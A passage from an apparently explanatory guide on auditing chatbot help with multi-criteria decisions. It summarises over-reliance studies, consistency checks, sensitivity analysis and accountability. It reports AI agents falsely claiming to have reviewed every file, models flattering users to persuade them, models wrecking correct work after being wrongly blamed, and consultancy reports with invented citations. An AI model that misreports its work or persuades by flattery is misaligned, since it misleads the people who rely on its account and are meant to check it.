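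| Experience of the reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The setting was artificial because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate.

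An office manager is hard to place in this table because they may know the office better than anyone and still have no experience of setting weights. Knowing the office helps the manager notice that the chatbot has the wrong number of employees, but it probably helps less with noticing that a weight of 0.4 is too high for security.

### When the model does better alone

On average, a human and a machine together do not do better than the better of the two alone, although the expectation that they will is a common argument for keeping people involved. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

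People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, the average difference was positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero.

Who was better to begin with mattered most. When the human was better alone, adding AI improved on both (0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding the human made the result worse than the AI's (−0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

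| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI has misclassified a review.

Most of that evidence predates modern chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers 420 papers and is limited to generative AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). Teams did better when the human and the AI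 handled different parts of a task, but that comparison is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The dermatology study is also consistent with this. Its published rates imply that CORA alone correctly answered about 88% of the 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, while physicians using it were correct in 82.6% of all their decisions. On factual questions where the model is clearly better, people who followed it more often would therefore get more answers right, even though they would also copy more of its errors.

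This is a good argument for letting a chatbot collect prices and changing its figures only when a source contradicts them. It doesn't apply to weights, because there is no "AI alone" score that the office could fall short of. A multi-criteria decision includes both kinds of task, so it is well suited to dividing the work between the office and the chatbot.

### Deciding first and other forced pauses

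If people follow advice because they haven't thought about the question, making them think first should reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) using *cognitive forcing*, meaning any feature that interrupts quick acceptance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was lower but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

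Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own decision, which they could then revise.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it named the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Named the right ingredient on those questions | 49% | 8% | 27% |
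| Best replacement overall, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, a modest effect (standardised difference 0.36). On questions where the AI was wrong, people with an obstacle still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because losses on other questions offset the gains on these. Participants also found the system more complex with an obstacle. The three obstacles didn't differ measurably from one another, so the study provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting.

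Physicians in the dermatology study had also decided first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the order directly in *From Tool to Teammate*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion on up to six difficult cases. Graders who didn't know the source scored the diagnoses, the reasons for them and the proposed next steps.

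| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Own opinion first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the analysis |

The order made no reliable difference to the total score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect treatment, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 percentage points higher than those who decided first. Deciding first did not help here, perhaps because the AI was usually right.

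It also had the side effect of influencing the model's diagnoses, because clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the chat contained them, and in 3% when it didn't. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, so the office should keep both its own weights and any preference for a supplier out of the chat until the chatbot has answered.

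Given these results, deciding before seeing the advice looks like a weak way to get more facts right. The case for it is stronger when the answer is the user's to decide. Without an initial judgment, nobody can calculate the weight of advice or notice that a criterion's weight has changed. If an office wrote down 0.5 for cost on Monday and finds 0.4 in the spreadsheet on Friday, it can ask why, but it would have nothing to compare if it had started with the chatbot's weights. Listing criteria beforehand also preserves concerns that only the office knows about.

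### Explanations that make checking cheap

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together, although many people expect them to prevent over-reliance by letting users spot flaws in the AI's reasoning. The 2026 follow-up found larger gains over unaided humans when the AI gave an explanation, but it didn't isolate explanations as the cause.

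To explain the mixed results, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. Huang and colleagues use similar reasoning in their model, where a check has to be worth the effort.

In one experiment, people were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that size alone takes a long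 time, but following a highlighted path until it hits a wall is quick.

Few chatbot explanations make an error easy to see. "Security deserves 0.4 because data breaches can be very costly" would justify a weight of 0.2 equally well. Expressing the weight as a price makes an error easier to spot. If the chatbot says that its weights make one security point worth 20,000 euros a year, the manager can see at once that the office would never pay that. For a fact, the chatbot can make checking similarly easy by quoting the sentence in B's offer that contains the figure and giving the page number.

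Sources have a weakness of their own. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physicians' behaviour depended heavily on that rating:

| Physician's view of the citations | Gave up the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 2 of 25 |
| At least one supported it | 15 of 23 |

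Citations also helped people accept good advice. Physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought its citations supported it and in 34% when they didn't. So reading the source is useful, but a source that only seems to support a wrong answer removes most of the user's resistance to it. Part of the difference may be due to reverse causation, since physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing might read its citations more generously.

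*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, summarises research on other chatbot features. People rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. Explanations can increase reliance, whereas sources can help people reject wrong answers. Questions that prompt users to reason about an answer help them tell flawed claims from sound ones. A user can ask for such questions, for example by telling the chatbot to respond to a request for weights with two questions about the office's priorities.

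Chatbots don't always include warnings that would make users think twice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) statistics that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. When asked to assess the evidence academically, the models pointed out this problem in at least 92% of their answers. When asked for practical advice, they did so in at most 18%. For example, suppose a survey finds that supplier C's customers have fewer data leaks. A chatbot asked which supplier to choose may present this as a benefit of C, although careful companies may be more likely to choose C in the first place.

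A one-sentence follow-up prompt asking the model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the warning back in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Okumura measured only what the models wrote, so the effect on readers' reliance is still unknown.

### Feedback

Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that experience without feedback may not teach people when to trust a chatbot. Participants had several conversations with a model that was either always correct or always wrong. When they received feedback after each conversation, they accepted the correct model's arguments 67% of the time and the wrong model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the correct model and 48% for the wrong one.

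Feedback was therefore the most effective measure in these studies, but also the hardest to provide outside a laboratory. An office learns whether B's price was right when the first invoice arrives, but it learns much later, if ever, whether B was the best choice, and it can't know how C would have worked out.

Before using a chatbot to collect 50 facts, the office can get some feedback on the chatbot's accuracy by asking it for five facts that staff already know and counting the errors. This tests only one kind of question, so a chatbot that gets five prices right may still be poor at estimating training time.

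Other influences are harder to control. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than simply stating the supposedly correct answer. In another comparison, participants accepted a language model's position in 83% of cases and a human adviser's in 65%. Flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy demanding mental work resisted best. If a chatbot praises the office's careful thinking just before suggesting a different weight, the office has reason to re-examine the suggestion.

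### Weights and criteria, where no answer is correct

Researchers in the medical studies could compare people's answers with diagnoses or cell counts, but there is no such standard for the weights an office gives its criteria. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in areas without a clear benchmark. They also argue that it is potentially more consequential there, because uncritical agreement can affect a person's autonomy.

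The food experiment comes closest to a multi-criteria decision, and it shows the difficulty. The AI ranked replacements on two criteria, the reduction in carbohydrates (c) and the similarity in flavour (f), using the harmonic mean:

2 × c × f ÷ (c + f)

An ingredient that cuts carbohydrates by 80% and is 40% similar in flavour scores 0.53, and one with 60% on both scores 0.60, so the study counted the second as the better answer. A person with diabetes might well choose the first, and this scoring would record a mistake. When the AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient, following it was an error for anyone. But the choice between two suitable replacements depended on a trade-off that the researchers had fixed. The obstacles clearly reduced over-reliance in choosing which ingredient to replace, the factual part of the task. For the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance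 fell from 30% to 26%, a reduction too small to be statistically reliable.

The tendency to move towards a suggested number probably carries over to weights. Like weights, the pathologists' percentages were on a continuous scale, and the pathologists moved about halfway to the suggested number even though the question had a physical answer. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were easier to persuade the less sure they were, and somebody who has never thought about the value of a security point is likely to be very unsure. The budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, described earlier, also supports this, since participants shifted money between departments after talking to a biased chatbot. However, people may give a chatbot less authority over their own wishes than over a tissue sample, so we can't predict the size of the effect from the medical figures.

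The usual benchmark for good use of advice doesn't apply to setting weights. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while moving 50% is generally rational if the adviser is well-intentioned and independent. Averaging makes sense when two people estimate the same quantity, because they tend to make different errors, which partly cancel out. But the office is deciding what it wants, while the chatbot is guessing what similar offices usually want. If one gives security a weight of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.4, averaging produces 0.3, which neither the office's priorities nor the chatbot's guess supports.

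Researchers could still detect undue influence on weights without knowing the right weights. They could suggest a cost weight of 0.3 to a random half of the participants and 0.7 to the rest, with equally vague reasons. If the first group settled on 0.44 on average and the second on 0.56, the difference would be 0.12, or 30% of the 0.4 gap between the suggestions. Because participants were assigned at random, that difference would be due to the suggestions and couldn't reflect what the participants wanted.

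The results on feedback suggest a further risk. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose adviser had been right four times accepted its argument for a false answer in 96% of cases. In a multi-criteria decision, a chatbot can build up a similar record on facts and calculations before the user asks it for weights. Nine correct prices and ratings are good evidence that the tenth will be correct. They may well also make the chatbot's suggested weight of 0.4 for security more convincing, although they are no evidence of how much the office should value it. Setting the weights before the chatbot collects the data avoids this, provided that the office knows roughly how far apart the suppliers are and revisits the weights if the ranges turn out differently.

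When a weight changes after advice, the office can write one line explaining why. If the only explanation is that the chatbot suggested 0.4, the office should go back to the original 0.2 until it has a reason for the change.

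## Auditing the intermediate results

The office can return to its original weight of 0.2 only if it still has the number, and the same is true of the criteria, prices and rules it agreed earlier with the chatbot. So an audit needs a saved copy of what the office approved and tests that would expose errors in it.

### A checkpoint after each stage

A long chat is a poor place to keep approved results. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents, such as accounting ledgers and recipes, from 52 fields. Each edit was followed by its reverse, such as splitting a ledger by expense type and then merging it again, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, through a small number of serious errors that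 were easy to overlook. After two edits, these models still had 94% to 97% of the content right, so a short trial would have looked reassuring.

The researchers' employer later added some caveats. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that working systems can limit the damage by verifying each step. Newer models probably lose less. But an office that saves each approved result doesn't have to find out how much less. The procedure is short:

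1. At the end of a stage, the user asks the chatbot for the result as a plain table and copies it into a file outside the chat.
2. Somebody checks the file, and the person responsible for that stage approves it.
3. The office adds a version number and a date, and makes the file read-only.
4. The next stage starts in a new chat, with the approved file and without the old conversation.
5. When the chatbot returns a file, the user compares it with the approved version and undoes any change that nobody requested.
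6. If an earlier stage has to change, the office approves a new version and repeats the checks on everything that depends on it.

The last step matters when, for instance, a fourth supplier's offer widens the range of prices, because the approved weights then need to be reviewed again too.

| Stage | What the office saves | Who checks it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The question, the budget and what is already fixed | Decision maker | The chatbot compares prices for 200 users instead of 20 |
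| Criteria | The list, with measures and minimum requirements | Decision maker and the staff affected | A criterion vanishes, or two measure the same thing |
| Options | The suppliers, with a reason for each exclusion | A colleague who didn't run the search | A supplier is missing and nobody knows why |
| Scores | Facts with sources and dates, and a curve for each criterion | A colleague for the facts, the decision maker for the curves | The source has a different number, unit or date |
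| Weights | The ranges, the swing points and the weights | Decision maker | A range has changed but the weights haven't |
| Calculation | The spreadsheet or program, with its output | Somebody who can redo it | Two calculations give different totals |
| Sensitivity analysis | The values at which the winner changes | Whoever knows the doubtful figures | A plausible error is enough to change the winner |
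| Choice | The chosen supplier, and reasons for any departure from the ranking | Decision maker | The order form has a price that isn't in the approved file |

It helps if the person who checks the facts hasn't taken part in the chat, since people who have seen a suggested number tend to move towards it.

### Tests that expose errors

To find a wrong price, the office has to check the source, and it should do this for every fact that could change the winner. Errors in the decision model are easier to find, because the office can work out in advance how a correct model would behave on some tests.

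The office can test the program by adding a copy of supplier B that costs 1,000 euros more. B dominates the copy, so the copy must finish just below it, with 60.2 points to B's 61. If the copy finishes above B, the program is scoring higher costs as better. If they tie, the program is leaving out cost or rounding too much. The office can also check the real options, because if a dominated supplier comes first, one of the scores, directions or weights is wrong.

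For a DEX model, counting the rules in a table shows whether it has the right number. To test whether the table is monotone, the user only needs to compare each rule with its neighbours, the rules in which a single input is one step better. The hiring table has 17 such pairs, but a table with four inputs of four values each has 768, so a short script should compare them. A chatbot can write the script, and the user can test it on a copy of the table with one bad rule added.

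To recompute the results independently, a colleague types the nine saved facts and three saved weights into an empty spreadsheet and writes new formulas, because copying the old ones would also copy any mistakes in them.

A model's judgment-based scores and comparisons have no right answer to test against, but the office can check whether they change when they shouldn't. The simplest test is to ask the same question several times in new chats. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review all of them three times with the same instructions. It found 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three runs. A single run is of little use if the office's scores vary that much. Stable scores may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

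Reversing the order of the options catches biases that repetition misses, such as the strong preference for the first option that Boresta and colleagues found in a small model. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this check in a method for weighting the criteria that one AI uses to grade another's answers. A language model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, and the method accepts the result only if the model prefers the same criterion both times. Otherwise, the method records the two criteria as equally important.

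The user can also reword the prompt, for instance by replacing the suppliers' names with letters or leaving out which one the office prefers, and check that scores for the same facts don't change.

Reviewers should use neutral wording when they question a result. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how AI agents respond when somebody wrongly blames their work. In each of the 365 tasks, a message blamed correct work for a later problem. The agent couldn't reach the evidence needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Of the 14 models tested in one common setup, the worst damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged theirs after finding evidence that supported the original. An office that writes "you got B's price wrong, fix it" may therefore lose a correct price. It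 is safer to write "What yearly price does B's offer give? Quote the sentence." The agents also damaged work they had just completed more often than work with saved evidence behind it, which is a reason to keep the source next to each approved figure.

The user can compare the current model with the saved one in a minute by subtracting one spreadsheet of numbers from the other. Every cell should be zero. The user can compare rules and other text with a program that highlights differences between files.

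### What the consistency ratio cannot show

Offices that use AHP can also check their comparisons by calculating the consistency ratio. Because the ratio has an official limit of 0.1, it is easy to mistake a passing score for proof that the judgments are sound. The table shows the ratio for different sets of judgments about the Pennsylvania hospital's three kinds of benefit.

| Judgments | Consistency ratio |
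|---|---|
| The planners' own (patients first, society last) | 0.033 |
| The exact opposite (society first, patients last) | 0.033 |
| Everything equally important | 0 |
| Patients over institution over society, with a 3 for every pair | 0.12 |

Reversing every judgment swaps the weights of patients and society, 0.637 and 0.105, but leaves the consistency ratio unchanged. Even a language model with no preference between the criteria can get a perfect ratio of 0. If it always picks the criterion that appears first, the rule that Yang and colleagues use sets every comparison to 1, which means equal importance. The rule is a sensible way to neutralise the bias, but the resulting ratio of 0 is not evidence of good judgment.

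The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The ranking is clear, but it fails the consistency check because two steps of 3 imply a 9 between patients and society. Yang and colleagues have this problem because their method uses the same number for every preference. They therefore treat the consistency ratio as a relative measure of contradiction and don't require strict consistency.

With only three criteria, even random answers often pass. Of the 4,913 ways to fill in such a matrix on the standard scale from 1 to 9, about 22% have a ratio within the usual limit of 0.1. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) uses this kind of calculation, with a different measure of inconsistency, to set limits for groups of experts. Random answers are much less likely to pass when there are more criteria, but *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons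 Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) quotes a simulation in which the larger matrices that did pass contained more contradictory judgments. It also remarks that perfectly consistent subjective judgments may be suspicious.

Some systems produce good consistency ratios without collecting anyone's judgments. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) calculates its comparisons from statistical distances in the data, which "enforces consistency by design". This is legitimate if the aim is to summarise data. A real panel with different priorities could also pass the consistency test as easily as the simulated panel Kampourakis and colleagues used.

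To find out whose preferences a matrix contains, the office has to ask who made each comparison. It can also compare the resulting weights with its swing weights, or convert them into euros. If several people answered separately, their agreement is worth measuring too. Han and colleagues did this with their law students. They checked each group's consistency, then counted how many groups reached the same final answer.

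### Repairs that change the answers

When a matrix fails the test, software can repair it by changing some of the comparisons. The hospital's matrix passes, but it is small enough to show what a repair does. Changing any one of the planners' three answers makes it perfectly consistent:

| Change | Patients | Institution | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.258 | 0.105 |
| Patients against society: 5 becomes 9 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 |
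| Patients against institution: 3 becomes 1.67 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Institution against society: 3 becomes 1.67 | 0.652 | 0.217 | 0.130 |

All three repairs have a ratio of 0, yet the institution's weight ranges from 0.217 to 0.333. Only the planners know which of their answers, if any, they would change.

Automatic repair changes inconsistent comparisons without consulting the people who made them. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) use AHP to have language models judge other models' answers. They accept consistency ratios up to 0.15. Above that limit, their program overwrites the comparisons that deviate most from what the others imply. If the ratio is still too high, the model makes all the comparisons again. This doesn't distort anyone's preferences in their experiments, because the comparisons came from a model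 and the benchmark has correct answers. But if an office ran its own comparisons through the same program, its priorities could change without anyone there noticing.

An improved ratio doesn't show that a change was harmless. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022) describes an algorithm that edits comparisons to push one option past another. In its example, the option ranked last of four rises to first, while the inconsistency index falls from 0.448 to 0.045. Anyone who looked only at the index would conclude that the judgments had improved.

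The decision maker can stay involved when a matrix is repaired. In *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2013) search for the smallest number of comparisons that would have to change for the matrix to pass. If there are only one or two, the cause may be inattention or a typing error, so the program can ask the decision maker about just those. A decision maker who insists on the original answers has to go through all the comparisons again. That seems harsh, given that Bozóki and colleagues themselves call any acceptance limit "somehow heuristic". If an office has reconsidered an answer and still believes it is right, the office could reasonably keep the answer, note the high ratio and test whether the winner depends on that answer.

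*CritLens* offers both approaches. Of 117 model-written matrices, 50 failed the test, and its automatic repair succeeded on all 50. When a user drags a weight to a new value, the same procedure looks for comparisons that pass the test and keep the weight as close as possible to that value. The user can also open a map of the contradictions, see which comparisons clash and change them one step at a time. This mode is better for an audit because the user makes each change. A chatbot can similarly ask, "You said 3, 3 and 5, but the first two imply that the third should be 9. Which one would you change?" The office should save the old answer, the new one and both sets of weights.

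### Which figures to check first

A sensitivity analysis tells the office where an error would matter. At the office's own weights, B leads with 61 points to 50 each for A and C. Suppose the weight of cost is w, and training and security keep their ratio of 3 to 2. The totals are then:

- A: 100w
- B: 60w + 62(1 − w) = 62 − 2w
- C: 100(1 − w)

B beats C when w is above 38 ÷ 98 = 0.388, and it beats A when w is below 62 ÷ 102 = 0.608. With training at 60 swing points and security at 40, B wins if the office gives cost anything from 64 to 155 points. The office gave it 100, so it doesn't need to decide whether 90 would be more accurate.

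The same calculation works for the other weights:

| Criterion | Weight | B wins between |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.388 and 0.608 |
| Training | 0.3 | 0.170 and 0.487 |
| Security | 0.2 | 0 and 0.344 |

The cost weight needs to be settled most carefully, because raising or lowering it by about a fifth is enough to change the winner. B would still rank first if security were dropped altogether.

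The facts are easier to analyze in euros. At the office's weights, B's 11-point lead is worth 13,200 euros a year, a training day 4,500 euros and a security point 6,000 euros. Dividing the lead by the euro value of a training day or a security point gives the error that each figure can contain before B loses first place. This calculation keeps the ends of the scales fixed so that the euro values don't change.

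| Figure | Value in the file | B loses first place if it |
|---|---|---|
| B's price | 84,000 euros | rises above 97,200 |
| C's price | 120,000 euros | falls below 106,800 |
| A's price | 60,000 euros | falls below 46,800 |
| B's training | 4.4 days | rises above 7.3 days |
| A's security rating | 4 | rises above 6.2 |
| C's training | 2 days | cannot, even at zero days |

B's quote deserves checking first, because an increase of 16% would change the winner. This could plausibly happen if B's price excludes a 20% tax that the other two prices include, in which case the comparable figure is 100,800 euros. C's quote comes next, since a discount of just over 11% would put C ahead. A's security rating would have to be wrong by more than two points to change the winner, but it was an estimate without a source when the chatbot first filled in the table. The entry for C's training needs little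 checking.

These limits apply to one error at a time. If B really costs 91,000 euros and needs 5.8 days of training, neither figure passes its limit, but B falls to 49.9 points and loses to both rivals. The limits also leave out minimum requirements. In the weighted sum, B's security rating could fall from 6 to 3.8 before B lost, but if the office's insurer requires at least a 5, a true rating of 4 would exclude B.

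Doctors face a similar problem when they decide which missing test results to wait for. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that links each check to the treatment options it could rule in or out. An offline study with 250 physicians scored treatment plans out of 100 on how well they met requirements set by specialists. Plans written with the system scored 12.9 points higher than unaided plans and 5.2 points higher than plans written with a search tool that used the same knowledge base. The study didn't measure patient outcomes.

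### Whether a second model can do the audit

A second chatbot can check the file quickly and find errors that the first one missed. Song's experiment tests this most directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the material, and the planted errors ranged from false facts to missing functions. The reviewers saw the material but not the conversation that produced it.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
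| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as well as a different one. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts are approximate because a program matched findings to errors by location and keywords. The table uses the run in which Claude did best.

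Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, not 85. This fits with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Choosing a model from another company helps, but if both models have learned the same outdated price, their agreement isn't evidence that the price is correct.

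A second model also raises false alarms. In about 9% of the false alarms from the other models, the reviewer seemed to be relying on its training data, most often when it flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A reviewer might similarly "correct" the name of a supplier's new product because the product isn't in its training data.

Another risk is deference to the first answer. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge whether pieces of code were secure, with notes attached that appeared to come from an analysis tool. The models tended to accept notes that a safeguard was present but to check notes that one was missing. When notes falsely listed a missing safeguard as present, four of the seven models in the main replication found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes. Notes that falsely listed a safeguard as missing did no significant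 harm to any of the 11 model configurations, apparently because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

The office's file also contains reassurance, such as a column headed "Confirmed". Nobody has tested whether such reassurance has the same effect as the notes on code, but the column is easy to delete from the second model's copy. Telling the models to treat the notes on code as unverified claims didn't work reliably. Having a model check each claim in a separate request worked better for one of the two models, raising its accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes were falsely reassuring.

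A model's statement that it has checked everything isn't evidence that it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models of September 2026 sets of files to review, all small enough for the models to process in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 did best at opening the files, but it opened all of them in only 47 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

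To check the first model's work independently, a second model therefore needs a new chat and the original offers, and it must not see the first model's verdict. For each of the nine facts, it should return the number it found, the sentence containing that number, and the page. Any missing row is then obvious, and a person can open three or four of the pages to check that the quotations are real. A spreadsheet should recompute the totals, because it doesn't make the same errors as a language model.

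A second model can flag inconsistencies in the weights, but it can't approve them. For example, it can flag that a weight of 0.2 for security implies 6,000 euros a point, while the office wrote elsewhere that it would gladly pay 10,000. The office then has to decide which figure is right. If the model instead suggests 0.3 as more typical, it adds another guess about what offices want.

### How much auditing a decision deserves

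B is worth 13,200 euros a year more than either rival by the office's own valuation. A day of checking that costs 300 euros therefore pays for itself within a year if it has more than a 2.3% chance of preventing that mistake. Errors close to a limit matter less. If B's true price is 98,000 euros, the office picks the wrong supplier but loses the equivalent of only 800 euros a year. The audit should focus on large errors, such as missing tax, a price for the wrong number of users or a reversed scale, and can ignore small differences.

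| Test | Small purchase | Office software | Public decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sources | For the two or three decisive facts | For all nine facts | For every fact, by somebody outside the project |
| Save approved versions | The final table | After each stage | After each stage, with the reasons for changes |
| Recompute the totals | Once in a spreadsheet | By a colleague | By an independent reviewer, from the raw inputs |
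| Vary weights and facts | Try one other set of weights | Work out the limits | Also combine errors and use each group's weights |
| Repeat, reverse and reword | Skip | For scores that a model gave | For every judgment a model contributed |
| Second model | Optional | For the facts | In addition to human review |

Someone buying a 200-euro printer can do the light version of the audit in about ten minutes, and a bad choice would probably do too little harm to justify an hour of checking. A city choosing where to build a clinic needs the full version, because an error would affect people who had no say in the analysis and might be impossible to reverse.

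The level of checking can change along the way. If the light check shows that one of three decisive figures is wrong, the others probably came from the same careless search, so it makes sense to open the rest of the sources before buying anything.

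## Signing off: who answers for the decision

After the checks, someone has to sign the order. *Doing* a step means producing its result, such as a table of prices. *Approving* it means accepting or rejecting that result. *Answering* for it means having to explain it later and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. A manager who compares three suppliers by hand and picks one does all of this alone. With a chatbot, these tasks can easily be split. The chatbot drafts the comparison in a minute, the manager approves it in another, and a year later the firm's director has to answer for weights and sources he or she never saw.

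The chatbot itself answers for nothing. It can apologise for a wrong price, but it has no money or job to lose. That leaves four parties:

| Party | Does | Approves | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | States the preferences | Criteria, weights and the choice | The priorities and the choice |
| Analyst | Runs the method | The method and the calculation | A suitable method and honest warnings |
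| Organisation | Assigns people and time | The use of a chatbot for this job | The decision, towards customers, staff and courts |
| Model's provider | Builds and runs the model | Nothing in this decision | The product, as far as law and contract require |

Answering for the analysis is harder than it looks. INFORMS's *Using Large Language Models to Create Analytics Solutions* (2024) describes how a working group from this operations research society used ChatGPT-4 to redo a finished project, which was to place rental hubs for a Dutch bicycle company. ChatGPT defined commuters as people who travel from home to work, but the company's commuters all live outside the city. Its first model also made everyone with the same entry point and destination use the same hub, which the problem didn't require. The group concluded that the practitioner keeps ultimate responsibility for the model. But its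 members included the professor who had led the original project, so they had a correct solution to compare with. An office manager working alone has no such solution, and answers for the method as well as the choice. That is a good reason to use a method the manager can explain, such as a weighted sum in a spreadsheet.

The AI provider usually carries little of the risk. Providers commonly limit their liability in their terms of service and tell users to check the output, so an office that buys the wrong software because of an invented price will probably bear the loss itself.

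### Advice that nobody had checked

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the review under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to Associated Press reports from that October, Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, though Deloitte didn't say publicly whether the model had caused the errors. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

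Deloitte's staff and the department both approved the review, but someone outside both organisations found its errors. Deloitte lost part of its fee, and taxpayers paid the rest.

A second case followed within weeks. The Canadian news site The Independent reported in November 2025 that a health workforce plan Deloitte had prepared for Newfoundland and Labrador cited at least four papers that don't exist. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Some of the false citations named real researchers. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

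Both cases came to light because anyone can look up a reference. If a chatbot had chosen a weight for the client, readers would have had no similar way to find out, so publicly known cases probably understate how often advice reflects priorities other than the client's.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

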